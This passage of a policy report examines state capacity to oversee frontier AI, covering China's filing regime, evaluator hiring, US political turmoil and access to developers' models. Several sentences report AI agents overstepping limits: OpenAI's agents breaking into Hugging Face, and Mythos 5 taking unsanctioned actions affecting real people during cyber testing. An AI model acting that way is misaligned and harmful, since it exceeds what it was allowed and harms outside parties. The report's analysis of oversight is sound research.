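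The pace also rose during 2026. The regulator added 48 services in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October. The Chinese New Year holiday probably explains part of the slow start.

Approval times are less well documented. GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing cut its average from four months to two by giving companies one-to-one guidance. This is the city's own figure, and it leaves out companies still waiting because it averages only completed filings. Beijing accounts for about a quarter of the national total, with 325 services by late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). If the two-month average held nationwide, about 133 services would have been under review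 at any given time that autumn.

### Why it could grow so fast

The regulator had binding authority from the start. A Chinese developer can't offer a model to the public without submitting it for review, whereas an American developer can do so in Britain.

Provincial offices share the work with national reviewers. In April 2024, Shanghai published its own procedure for accepting filings (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), and Beijing runs a telephone line for applicants. Local offices also handle apps that call approved models, and 955 such apps had registered by October 2026. National reviewers can therefore concentrate on the underlying models.

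China's censorship apparatus was probably its biggest advantage. Officials already had a legal catalogue of forbidden content, and the definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" in the 2024 document came from earlier rules for websites. Internet companies already employed moderators and kept lists of blocked words. A government that wants to test for deception or loss of control has no such catalogue and has to develop many of its tests from scratch.

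Companies also do most of the work, writing the questions, running the tests and paying for both, much as drug companies produce the evidence for their own products. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the current standard. A company could make the questions easy or train its model on them, so the officials' own tests are an important safeguard.

In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up with the volume of filings and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. If the number of reviewers has stayed the same since then, the time available for each filing has fallen by about 60 percent. More staff, better software or simpler cases could have offset the increase in filings, but outsiders can't tell without staffing figures.

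Updates are another weak point. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but they don't need a new state test. In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded a filing change for only one of the more than 1,100 services already on its list. Developers surely updated far more than one model in those two months, so most new versions of approved services probably reach the public without another state review.

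Many products also seem to escape the review or break the rules afterwards. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree's digest for July, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is almost nine times the 1,586 services and apps that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. The campaign may have counted products differently, but review before release doesn't remove the need for enforcement later.

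### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

The filing tests seem to work at least partly for political content. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes tests in which leading Chinese models refused questions about subjects like Tiananmen and Xinjiang, gave evasive answers or repeated the state's position. Developers might have trained them this way without a filing regime, since they face other censorship laws.

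None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The questions on terrorism or national security could include requests for help with a weapon, but they test whether the chatbot refuses, not whether the underlying model could help. The standard also doesn't require testers to keep attacking a model's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 questions, each asked once, could easily miss a weakness like the one behind UK AISI's anthrax result, which took thousands of prompts to expose.

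The 2024 document at least told companies to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in malware and in biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the current standard drops the passage.

A larger gap is that the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). A developer could use a powerful model internally to automate its own AI research without ever having to file it, even though that may be the model that most needs reviewing if timelines are short.

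Official interest in frontier risks has grown. In September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's usual focus on content. A year later, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework in September 2026.

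State-backed testers have started to cover some of these risks too. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a new safety benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, it added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This is probably the best public evidence that Chinese state bodies are building the technical skills that the filing regime lacks. But the benchmark isn't part of the filing standard, and it belongs to a different part of the government from the Cyberspace Administration. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that bureaucratic capacity, with many agencies and overlapping mandates, may limit cooperation between China and the United States more immediately than mistrust does.

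Binding rules have moved more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but adds no legal requirements, AI Safety in China reports. TC260 has proposed eight standards for AI agents and wants to prioritise six over one to two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The proposed standards deal mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, though they include limits on agents' autonomy. Two years would be too slow if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

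Some official advisers don't expect to need such rules soon. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. That ranking is defensible if transformative AI is far off. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, which is a danger regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

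Outside the government, Concordia AI has built a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The filing regime had been running for about two years by then.

### Rapid capacity or shallow checks

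The regime is an encouraging example of a government building AI oversight quickly. It reviewed dozens of services in its first five months and hundreds a year soon afterwards. Companies accepted the delay, and Chinese developers still released competitive models. The regime also lets the state demand changes before the public gets access. Adding a test for dangerous capabilities would probably require a new standard rather than a new law. TC260 took about four months to turn its October 2023 draft into the 2024 document, so a first version of the new standard could come quickly if officials knew what to put in it.

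On a sceptical reading, the regime grew so fast because its checks are shallow. Reviewers look for familiar content in short answers, using tests that the companies mostly run themselves. If so, a high number of approved services is no evidence that the state could recognise a model able to design a pathogen or evade its developer's control. Western governments also couldn't copy the regime's main advantage without copying its censorship, which most of them would rightly refuse to do.

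Both interpretations are partly right, because they concern different parts of capacity. China quickly built legal authority and access, which would be valuable in any oversight regime. There is much less public evidence that its reviewers have the skill to test for the most serious risks. It is therefore reasonable, when measuring testing reach, to count a Chinese filing as state review but not as a test of dangerous capabilities.

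Evaluating every model in depth would take far more staff than routine review. This rough estimate assumes that a routine filing takes five person-days and that a deep evaluation takes 40 people 21 working days, or 840 person-days. If each person works 220 days a year, about 14 people could handle 600 routine filings a year. Giving all 600 the deep evaluation would take about 2,300 people. Giving it only to the ten most capable models, and a routine check to the rest, would take about 52.

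These inputs are guesses, and the total excludes support staff and the work of building the tests. Still, a government could check every model lightly through a quick filing and use the filings to find the few that need serious testing, provided that they also cover models used only inside companies. The number of specialists needed is small by the standards of the Chinese state, but they would have to be able to design and run those ten evaluations, and a large staff of content reviewers could not replace them.

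## Talent as a ceiling

China could hire content reviewers quickly, but people who can evaluate frontier models are much scarcer. An oversight body hits a talent ceiling when spending more can no longer add capable evaluators to its staff in the time available. Capable evaluators can design a test of a dangerous capability and judge the result without close supervision. A government could train almost any number of them in ten years, but if it has only two, it has to hire mostly people who can already do the work or are close to being able to.

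Governments may struggle to fill AI oversight posts because too few people have the skills, because the pay is too low, or because hiring is so slow or restrictive that good candidates go elsewhere. These problems need different remedies. For example, higher pay doesn't help a candidate whom nationality rules exclude, and faster hiring doesn't help if nobody qualified applies.

An agency may also lack evaluators simply because it can't afford them, which isn't a talent ceiling. The American centre is probably in this position. It had slightly over 20 staff in November 2025 (Institute for Law & AI, *Building AI surge capacity*, 2025), about as many as its congressional funding can pay for.

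### What governments and developers pay

The UK's AI Security Institute pays most of its recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The top rate combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Only senior leaders earn more. When the institute first advertised in 2023, it offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. The maximum has risen by about 7 percent in nearly three years, which is probably less than inflation.

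The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at $195,200 in Washington, almost exactly equal to £145,000. IFP argues that the centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this, which NIST can do under special pay authorities. The EU AI Office pays least, with its 2025 adverts offering $55,000 to $120,000 according to Transformer, although EU staff pay very little tax.

OpenAI's stock awards alone average $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), nearly eight times UK AISI's top rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the workforce at roughly 4,000 and the awards at 46 percent of revenue. The average probably overstates what a typical employee receives, since senior people tend to hold more of the stock and employees can't turn their shares into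 money until someone will buy them.

Governments can't match these salaries. Under the middle estimate, a stronger American regime would need 150 technical staff. Paying each of them $1.5 million would cost $225 million a year, well above the $136 million estimated for the whole regime. Governments therefore depend on people who will accept much less than they could earn elsewhere.

### Hiring rules

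The EU AI Office has the best-documented hiring problems. In autumn 2025 Transformer reported that recruitment took several months and that candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities, though apparently no formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there were very few European AI specialists and that many preferred the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

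The Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted people from Google, Oxford and UK AISI. But the unit still had no head, and the Office still had no lead scientific adviser nine months after applications for that post had closed. At least two of its staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, which added to Britain's capacity by reducing the EU's. A year later, staffing and budget limits were still hampering enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

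Britain is more open to foreigners. The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, but security vetting excludes some of them. The page lists two years of recent British residence as the usual minimum for the lower levels of clearance and ten years for the highest. The August advert lists five years for a clearance that the careers page lists at two, which might deter people with two to five years of residence from applying even though they meet the careers page's minimum.

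Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff. He also thinks that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot rare technical talent. This is plausible because the best evidence of such talent is often published work with the candidate's name on it.

UK AISI can bypass some of the usual civil service hiring procedure. Sought-after AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission let the institute appoint a small number of them without open competition, under preset conditions called Class Approvals, and later raised the limit. Candidates still face technical and behavioural interviews. The August advert lists four interviews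 and a take-home exercise, which would be hard to fit into a week.

US federal hiring is slow even when agencies use special hiring routes. The Institute for Law & AI found that these routes routinely take three to six months, which is no faster than the average of about 100 days for ordinary federal posts. Only citizens can get the clearances that much of the work requires, and rules on past drug use deter or disqualify others. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates.

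The American centre also has to replace people who leave. ABC News reports departures without giving a number, but in a team of about 20, each one removes roughly 5 percent of the staff. The centre lost a new director within days in April, and the Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. His successor would be the centre's third director in a year. This turnover makes the centre less attractive to people who would have to give up a developer's salary to join.

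### How many evaluators there are

Nobody has counted the people who evaluate frontier models, so the table gives a rough range. More than half of the total comes from rows marked as guesses. The low column takes into account that some technical staff do other research and that some staff in the EU unit work on law and policy.

| Where they work | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 60 | 100 | Published count of technical staff |
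| American centre | 10 | 20 | Slightly over 20 staff |
| EU AI Office's safety unit | 20 | 40 | About 40 staff |
| Other governments' institutes | 20 | 80 | Guess |
| METR and Apollo Research | 40 | 50 | About 50 staff in 2025 |
| Other independent testers | 30 | 100 | Guess |
| Developers | 100 | 300 | Guess |
| **Total** | **280** | **690** | |

The developers' row is the least certain. The Institute for Law & AI writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, but it doesn't say how many of them run evaluations. The table also leaves out people in intelligence agencies and the American national laboratories, where one interviewee thought there was more expertise than outsiders realise. If the National Security Agency employs 200 evaluators, for example, the United States has much more capacity than the table shows.

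If the United States, Britain and the EU each needed the 150 technical staff of the middle requirement, the total would be 450. In the high case, they already have 160 and would need another 290, nearly two-thirds of everyone now evaluating models at developers and independent testers. In the low case, they have 90 and would need another 360, more than twice the 170 people available outside government. Hiring that many would also take from developers the staff who find problems first.

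Hiring is harder for the American centre if every evaluator needs a clearance, which generally requires citizenship. If half of the evaluators outside government are US citizens, which is another guess, the centre would need 130 of 225 eligible people in the high case and 140 from a pool of only 85 in the low case. Many tests of cyber skills or safeguards don't need classified information, so the centre could avoid much of this shortage by requiring clearances only for classified work.

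These comparisons overstate the talent limit in two ways. Governments could share test results instead of each building a full team, and the pool of talent can grow. Organisations working on technical AI safety of all kinds had roughly 620 full-time staff in 2025, a number that had been growing by about 21 percent a year. That growth reflects past demand and funding, so more money could speed it up. But if the number of evaluators grew only that fast, it would double in about 3.6 years, while a requirement rising by 50 percent a year would more than quadruple in that time.

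### Mission, tours of duty and special pay

UK AISI's record is the best argument that governments haven't reached the ceiling yet. It roughly tripled its technical staff in 15 months while paying far less than AI developers do. The New York Times reports that many of these staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes coordination as important and under-resourced. The institute can also offer early access to several developers' models, which no single developer can.

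The next hundred people may be harder to recruit. The first to accept a large pay cut are presumably those who care most about the mission, so a government that wants to double its team has to persuade people who care less or have more to lose.

Many of the institute's staff see their time there as a temporary "tour of duty". The careers page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, who was research director, as former staff. If 150 evaluators each stay for two years, the government must hire 75 a year to keep the same number. If each newcomer also needs six months to become fully useful, the government must employ 200 people to get the work of 150.

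Governments can avoid part of the pay problem through secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government and can keep paying some of their salary. In the United States, the main law for this covers universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres but excludes companies, where most of the expertise is. Agencies can instead appoint company staff as expert consultants, but those consultants may not do work that regular employees already do, which at a testing centre could include much of the testing.

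Special pay authority would help most with senior evaluators, whose scarcity limits how many juniors a team can train. Raising 20 senior salaries by $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year before overheads, a small sum compared with IFP's $84 million for a fully equipped centre. These raises could cause resentment among other officials, but they would be much cheaper than raising everyone's pay.

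### Contractors and newcomers

Governments can also hire outside testers such as METR or Apollo Research. A contract avoids civil service pay scales and, if the work isn't classified, can avoid nationality rules. But it doesn't increase the number of qualified people. While METR's small staff test a model for the Commerce Department, they can't do their own research or test for anyone else.

Contracts are more useful for reaching people governments wouldn't otherwise employ, such as staff with security clearances at the research centres RAND and MITRE. The Institute for Law & AI suggests keeping experts on retainer and writing crisis clauses into contracts. It warns that large framework contracts take a long time to set up, so agencies have to arrange them in advance.

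Of these measures, only training newcomers enlarges the pool in the longer run. Beginners are plentiful, since AI safety fellowships are likely to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. But organisations lack senior researchers to supervise them, so they hire only the few who can already work alone.

A software engineer who knows language models well could probably run existing tests after three months and design new ones after a year. A recent graduate might need two years to lead an evaluation. Biology evaluations are harder to staff, because people with deep knowledge of both AI and dangerous pathogens are extremely rare, and a specialist in each would need time to learn the other's terminology. Short courses can't replace this expertise. Wallich helped develop AI training that has reached more than 400 British civil servants, but it gives them only a basic understanding of frontier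 AI, which isn't enough to make them evaluators.

The need for supervision limits growth even if money is plentiful. Suppose the American centre has ten experienced evaluators, and each can train two newcomers a year. If nobody leaves, it will have 30 evaluators after one year and 90 after two, still well short of 150. If a quarter leave each year, it will have about 50 after two years. The trainers would also test fewer models while teaching. Britain could add many more evaluators in two years, because it starts with several times as many people able to teach.

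### Conflicts of interest

The people best qualified to test a developer's models have often worked for that developer, may still own its shares and may want to go back. The shares are the most serious problem, because an evaluator who owns OpenAI stock gains if OpenAI's model passes and may also gain if Anthropic's fails. Barring that person from testing OpenAI's models therefore isn't enough, and barring them from testing any leading developer's models would leave them with little to do.

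Selling the shares solves this but can be very costly. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He told The New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right. The Institute for Law & AI points out that fewer people will do the same for a six-month secondment, especially if the job also restricts their later work.

Employing people through a non-profit doesn't necessarily remove conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that an adviser in the Biden White House used a little-known law to bring in staff. The adviser and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which critics called a conflict of interest. A similar arrangement at a testing body could lead people to doubt its results even when they are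 accurate.

According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, officials objected to the centre's new director partly because he had worked at Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be the simplest rule, but a bad one, because it would rule out the largest group of evaluators in the table above.

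A narrower set of rules would lose fewer people. Evaluators could sell their shares in AI companies, avoid evaluating their former employer's models for a year, and have their findings checked by a colleague with a different background. The hope of a future job is harder to police because evaluators don't have to declare it. That hope could tempt an evaluator to soften a report, although finding a serious flaw is also a good way to impress an employer. A government could pay leavers to wait six months before joining a developer whose models they had tested. For 50 leavers on the top ordinary federal salary, this would cost about $4.9 million a year, less than 4 percent of the middle requirement.

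### How to recognise a talent ceiling

The clearest sign of a talent ceiling is an agency that has money for evaluators but can't spend it. This counts only if the agency was free to hire, since late budgets and hiring freezes also leave money unspent. Another sign is a post that is advertised repeatedly. In 2026, one copy of UK AISI's advert for a model transparency researcher had a deadline of 24 May, and another copy, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, had a deadline of 7 June. A two-week extension is very weak evidence, since employers extend deadlines for many reasons. The EU's nine-month search for a scientific adviser is much stronger evidence.

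Postponed tests are a third sign, if staffing caused the delay. UK AISI's pause in cyber testing last summer doesn't count, because the institute stopped for security reasons.

None of these signs identifies the cause, so an agency would need to record why candidates drop out. Refused offers suggest that pay is too low, withdrawals during a long wait suggest that hiring is too slow, and a shortage of applicants who pass the technical test suggests that the skills are scarce. Agencies could publish counts of all three without revealing anything about the models they test.

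By these signs, the EU has probably hit a ceiling, and pay and hiring rules explain much of it. The American centre hasn't had enough money to test its ceiling. Britain will soon provide the best test, because UK AISI is due to receive another £120 million. If its technical staff has barely grown 18 months after the money starts to arrive, and much of the salary money is unspent, even the most successful recruiter among these bodies will have run out of people it can hire in time.

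## Politics as a ceiling

An oversight body can have money and good applicants and still stall or shrink, because the politicians above it can change its mission, remove its director or give its work to another agency. A projection of steady growth leaves out these setbacks. They cause longer delays than they seem to, since a body has to rebuild what it lost before it can grow again.

The American centre would close its funding gap in 2.9 years if its budget grew by 80 percent every year and the requirement stayed fixed. If every third year brought no growth, closing the gap would take about 4.4 years on average. It would take about 6.3 years if the centre lost 30 percent of its capacity every third year, and about 15 years if it lost that much every second year.

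### The American centre since 2025

Axios reported in February 2025 that the Trump administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. It was unclear whether officials disliked the institute's work or had picked the people easiest to fire. The week before, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

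It is also unclear how many people the institute lost, though it had only slightly over 20 staff that November. Any American agency that grows quickly is vulnerable to this threat, because federal employees usually spend at least their first year on probation, when managers can dismiss them far more easily. If an agency doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of its people are on probation. At the 3.5-fold annual growth that the American centre needs to be ready in two years, the share is 71 percent. New capacity would therefore be easiest to destroy just after a hiring surge.

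The evidence of shrinkage is clearer at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three bodies that President Trump's June 2026 order put in charge of classified model testing. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, reports that the agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by another $700 million.

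The testing centre's mission changed in June 2025, when the administration took "safety" out of its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Mitchell. Axios notes that the centre kept testing models, although many people had expected it to switch from safety to speeding up AI development. The change therefore probably reduced its technical capacity less than critics had feared.

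The centre's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had recently left Anthropic, as director. Axios reports that officials pushed him out after four days on the job, but Mitchell writes that the department picked someone else while he was still completing the hiring formalities. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

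Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term. Fall welcomed the centre's new testing agreements in May, but by 20 July he had resigned. The Commerce Department gave no reason, Rozen reported for Reuters. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily and was still in charge that November.

Between those two events, the administration restricted what the centre could publish. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, writes that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's order. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre could still test models and work with other agencies.

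By November, ABC News was reporting, too strongly, that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of another Chinese model, followed six days later. The centre's publication list at NIST also has later guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps its users, open for comment until February 2027.

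The list lacks recent evaluations of individual American models. The latest is apparently a joint test with Britain from the Biden years, so such evaluations seem to have been rare even before June. The halt therefore took away less than the headlines implied. But it came a month after the centre widened its access to five American developers, when it would have had much more to publish. Without those results, outside researchers can't check the centre's methods, and members of Congress have less evidence that a bigger budget would be well spent. In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

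### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the director's job.

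Two former officials said in an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that this will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded.

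The records of the two new supervisors lend some support to both views. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and needed them to recruit talented people for tours of duty, FedScoop reported. Cairncross, however, helped order the publication halt.

The centre benefits from a shorter route to the people who decide on releases. Any loss of independence is harder to detect, because outsiders can't see the test results and so can't tell whether anyone has softened a report. The president's budget request in February will show whether being closer to decision-makers has brought the centre money. The best evidence that it remains independent would be a published finding that embarrassed a large American developer. The informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who gave an order, though a later administration could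 easily end it.

### Support in Congress and from OpenAI

The centre has influential defenders in both parties. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked them to let the centre continue its mission alongside the National Security Agency (NSA) and publish its research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). One reason he gave was that the centre had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products by publicly exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out three weeks later. Nothing shows that the letter caused this, but Budd's argument fits what the administration has since allowed the centre to publish.

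The House Science Committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill the day before Budd's letter. Roll Call reports that the bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, stressed the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI and said the centre had to be "adequately funded".

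The committee was more willing to give the centre work than resources. It adopted a Democratic amendment requiring the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, probably the most important subject for a government that expects transformative AI soon. But Obernolte withdrew both his $100 million amendment and one that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts, according to the House Science Committee. Members may return to both, but for now the bill would widen the gap between the centre's duties and its capacity.

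Kratsios made his remark about resources the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Obernolte told the hearing that the attack showed how urgent the centre's mission was. In early June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed making the centre the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wanted civilian scientists in charge, whereas the president's order, issued the same week, had put the NSA in charge.

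OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a strong federal tester. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a single national regime that incorporates the approach of state laws, which would spare developers from dealing with many different sets of rules. That interest doesn't make its support insincere, but the company might be less enthusiastic about a centre that could block its releases. The document describes the centre as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump", which is true of the centre's access to models but not of its regular funding.

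### How Britain and the EU compare

Britain's AI Security Institute has had much steadier political support. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and it has since survived Labour's election victory in 2024, a change of name in February 2025 and Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister in July 2026. Its technical staff grew through the election and the renaming, and Burnham's government has promised it more money. It also published a highly embarrassing account of its own agents' misbehaviour in the same summer that the American centre paused its reports.

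Part of the explanation is probably that Britain sets departmental budgets for several years at a time and that its civil servants mostly keep their jobs when ministers change. The institute also has no powers that a developer would want to remove, though that may not last. In October, Taylor (2026) described it in *The UK's AI Security Institute* as treading "a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder". If Parliament gave the institute the right to demand models, companies would have more reason to lobby against it. Steady support at home also doesn't protect it from politics abroad, as the White House's September request to withhold models showed.

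In the EU, legislators weakened some duties while the AI Office gained new powers. The 2026 AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act, postponed the main rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers uses such as screening job applicants. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these systems, a 16-month delay, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, a 12-month delay. Some providers also got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

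The Omnibus left the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule, and they began on 2 August. Because national authorities were to police most high-risk uses, the Omnibus did little direct harm to frontier oversight. The Office still prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. It also can't enforce the rules against most models released before August 2025 until August 2027, when few of them will still be at the frontier.

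The speed of the change is less reassuring. Legislators adopted it within nine months of the European Commission's proposal in November 2025, whereas the AI Act took 63 months from proposal to enforcement. Postponing a duty is easier than writing one, and repealing the Office's powers would meet more resistance, but a government can still lose legal powers faster than it gained them.

### Which limits would outlast a crisis

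Short budget cycles are a lasting problem in the United States because Congress decides most agencies' funding every year. Even if each annual decision had an 80 percent chance of favouring growth, and the decisions were independent, the chance of five such decisions in a row would be only 33 percent. A crisis could produce an emergency budget, but Congress would have to vote again on the following year's. Congress can reduce this risk by making money available for several years, which would also let the centre promise recruits that their jobs will last.

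Rivalry between agencies is easier to remove. Gizmodo reports that some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work the testing centre was already doing. The order assigned the classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and gave the Commerce Department only an advisory role. According to the Brennan Center, another part of the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order, apparently on a tip from another company and before the new testing process could have started.

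Some overlap between agencies is useful because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes. But evaluators are scarce, and when several small teams compete for them, every team can end up too weak. A president could end most of this rivalry with one clear order. A crisis would provide a reason to issue that order, but it might first worsen the rivalry by giving each agency more to gain.

Fear of losing to China will probably last as long as the two countries compete, and a crisis could strengthen it. Budd and Babin both use it to argue for the testing centre, and it encourages evaluations of Chinese models and secure work with intelligence agencies, but it also makes officials much more reluctant to delay an American release. A government driven mainly by this fear could become very good at finding dangers in American models and still be unwilling to stop their release. An agreement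 with China that each side could verify would weaken the fear, but a domestic accident alone probably would not.

Industry lobbying will last too, since AI companies have a lot at stake and more money each year to defend it. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade President Trump to hold off on the executive order in May. Sacks dropped his opposition after officials shortened the review period. The Brennan Center adds that some developers had given large sums to President Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. A disaster would make such lobbying embarrassing for a while, but companies could still influence the details of a new law months later, when the public was paying less attention.

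Public opinion is the limit a crisis could remove fastest. The Associated Press describes growing public anxiety about AI, yet the centre's regular funding hasn't risen, perhaps partly because worried voters have no particular reason to know the centre exists. An accident with many victims could make its budget an election issue, but voters' interest would probably fade unless legislators acted quickly.

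The centre's most visible problems would be the easiest to fix, with or without a crisis. The administration could appoint a permanent director and lift the publication halt within weeks, without a vote in Congress. A later administration could reverse both steps just as quickly. Obernolte's bill would give the centre a firmer legal basis, and Congress could strengthen it by requiring the centre to publish its findings on American models after a fixed delay, except for details that would help an attacker. Officials could still leave the director's post empty, but they would find it harder to withhold the findings from Congress and the public.

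## Dependence on developers as a ceiling

An oversight body can study only what it gets to see, even if it has money, good applicants and political support. If developers decide what it sees, hiring more people may add little. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no regulatory power, and The New York Times reports that its researchers don't learn how companies train the leading models. METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

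That access let a tiny team estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Outsiders have weaker evidence on this question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Scores for unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

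### What developers control

Evaluators depend on developers first for access to the models. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. It is unclear whether Anthropic or other officials caused the delay, but the agency couldn't have ended it by hiring more staff.

Developers also influence how much time evaluators get. The June order sets no minimum period of early access, and a finding can arrive too late to matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after that date, and METR's staff started work at the company only after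 the first 28 of those days. By November, Anthropic had released newer models.

Some dangers appear only in model versions without safeguards. Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An institute that could test only Fable 5, the version with safeguards, might have seen the model refuse the exercise and missed this behaviour.

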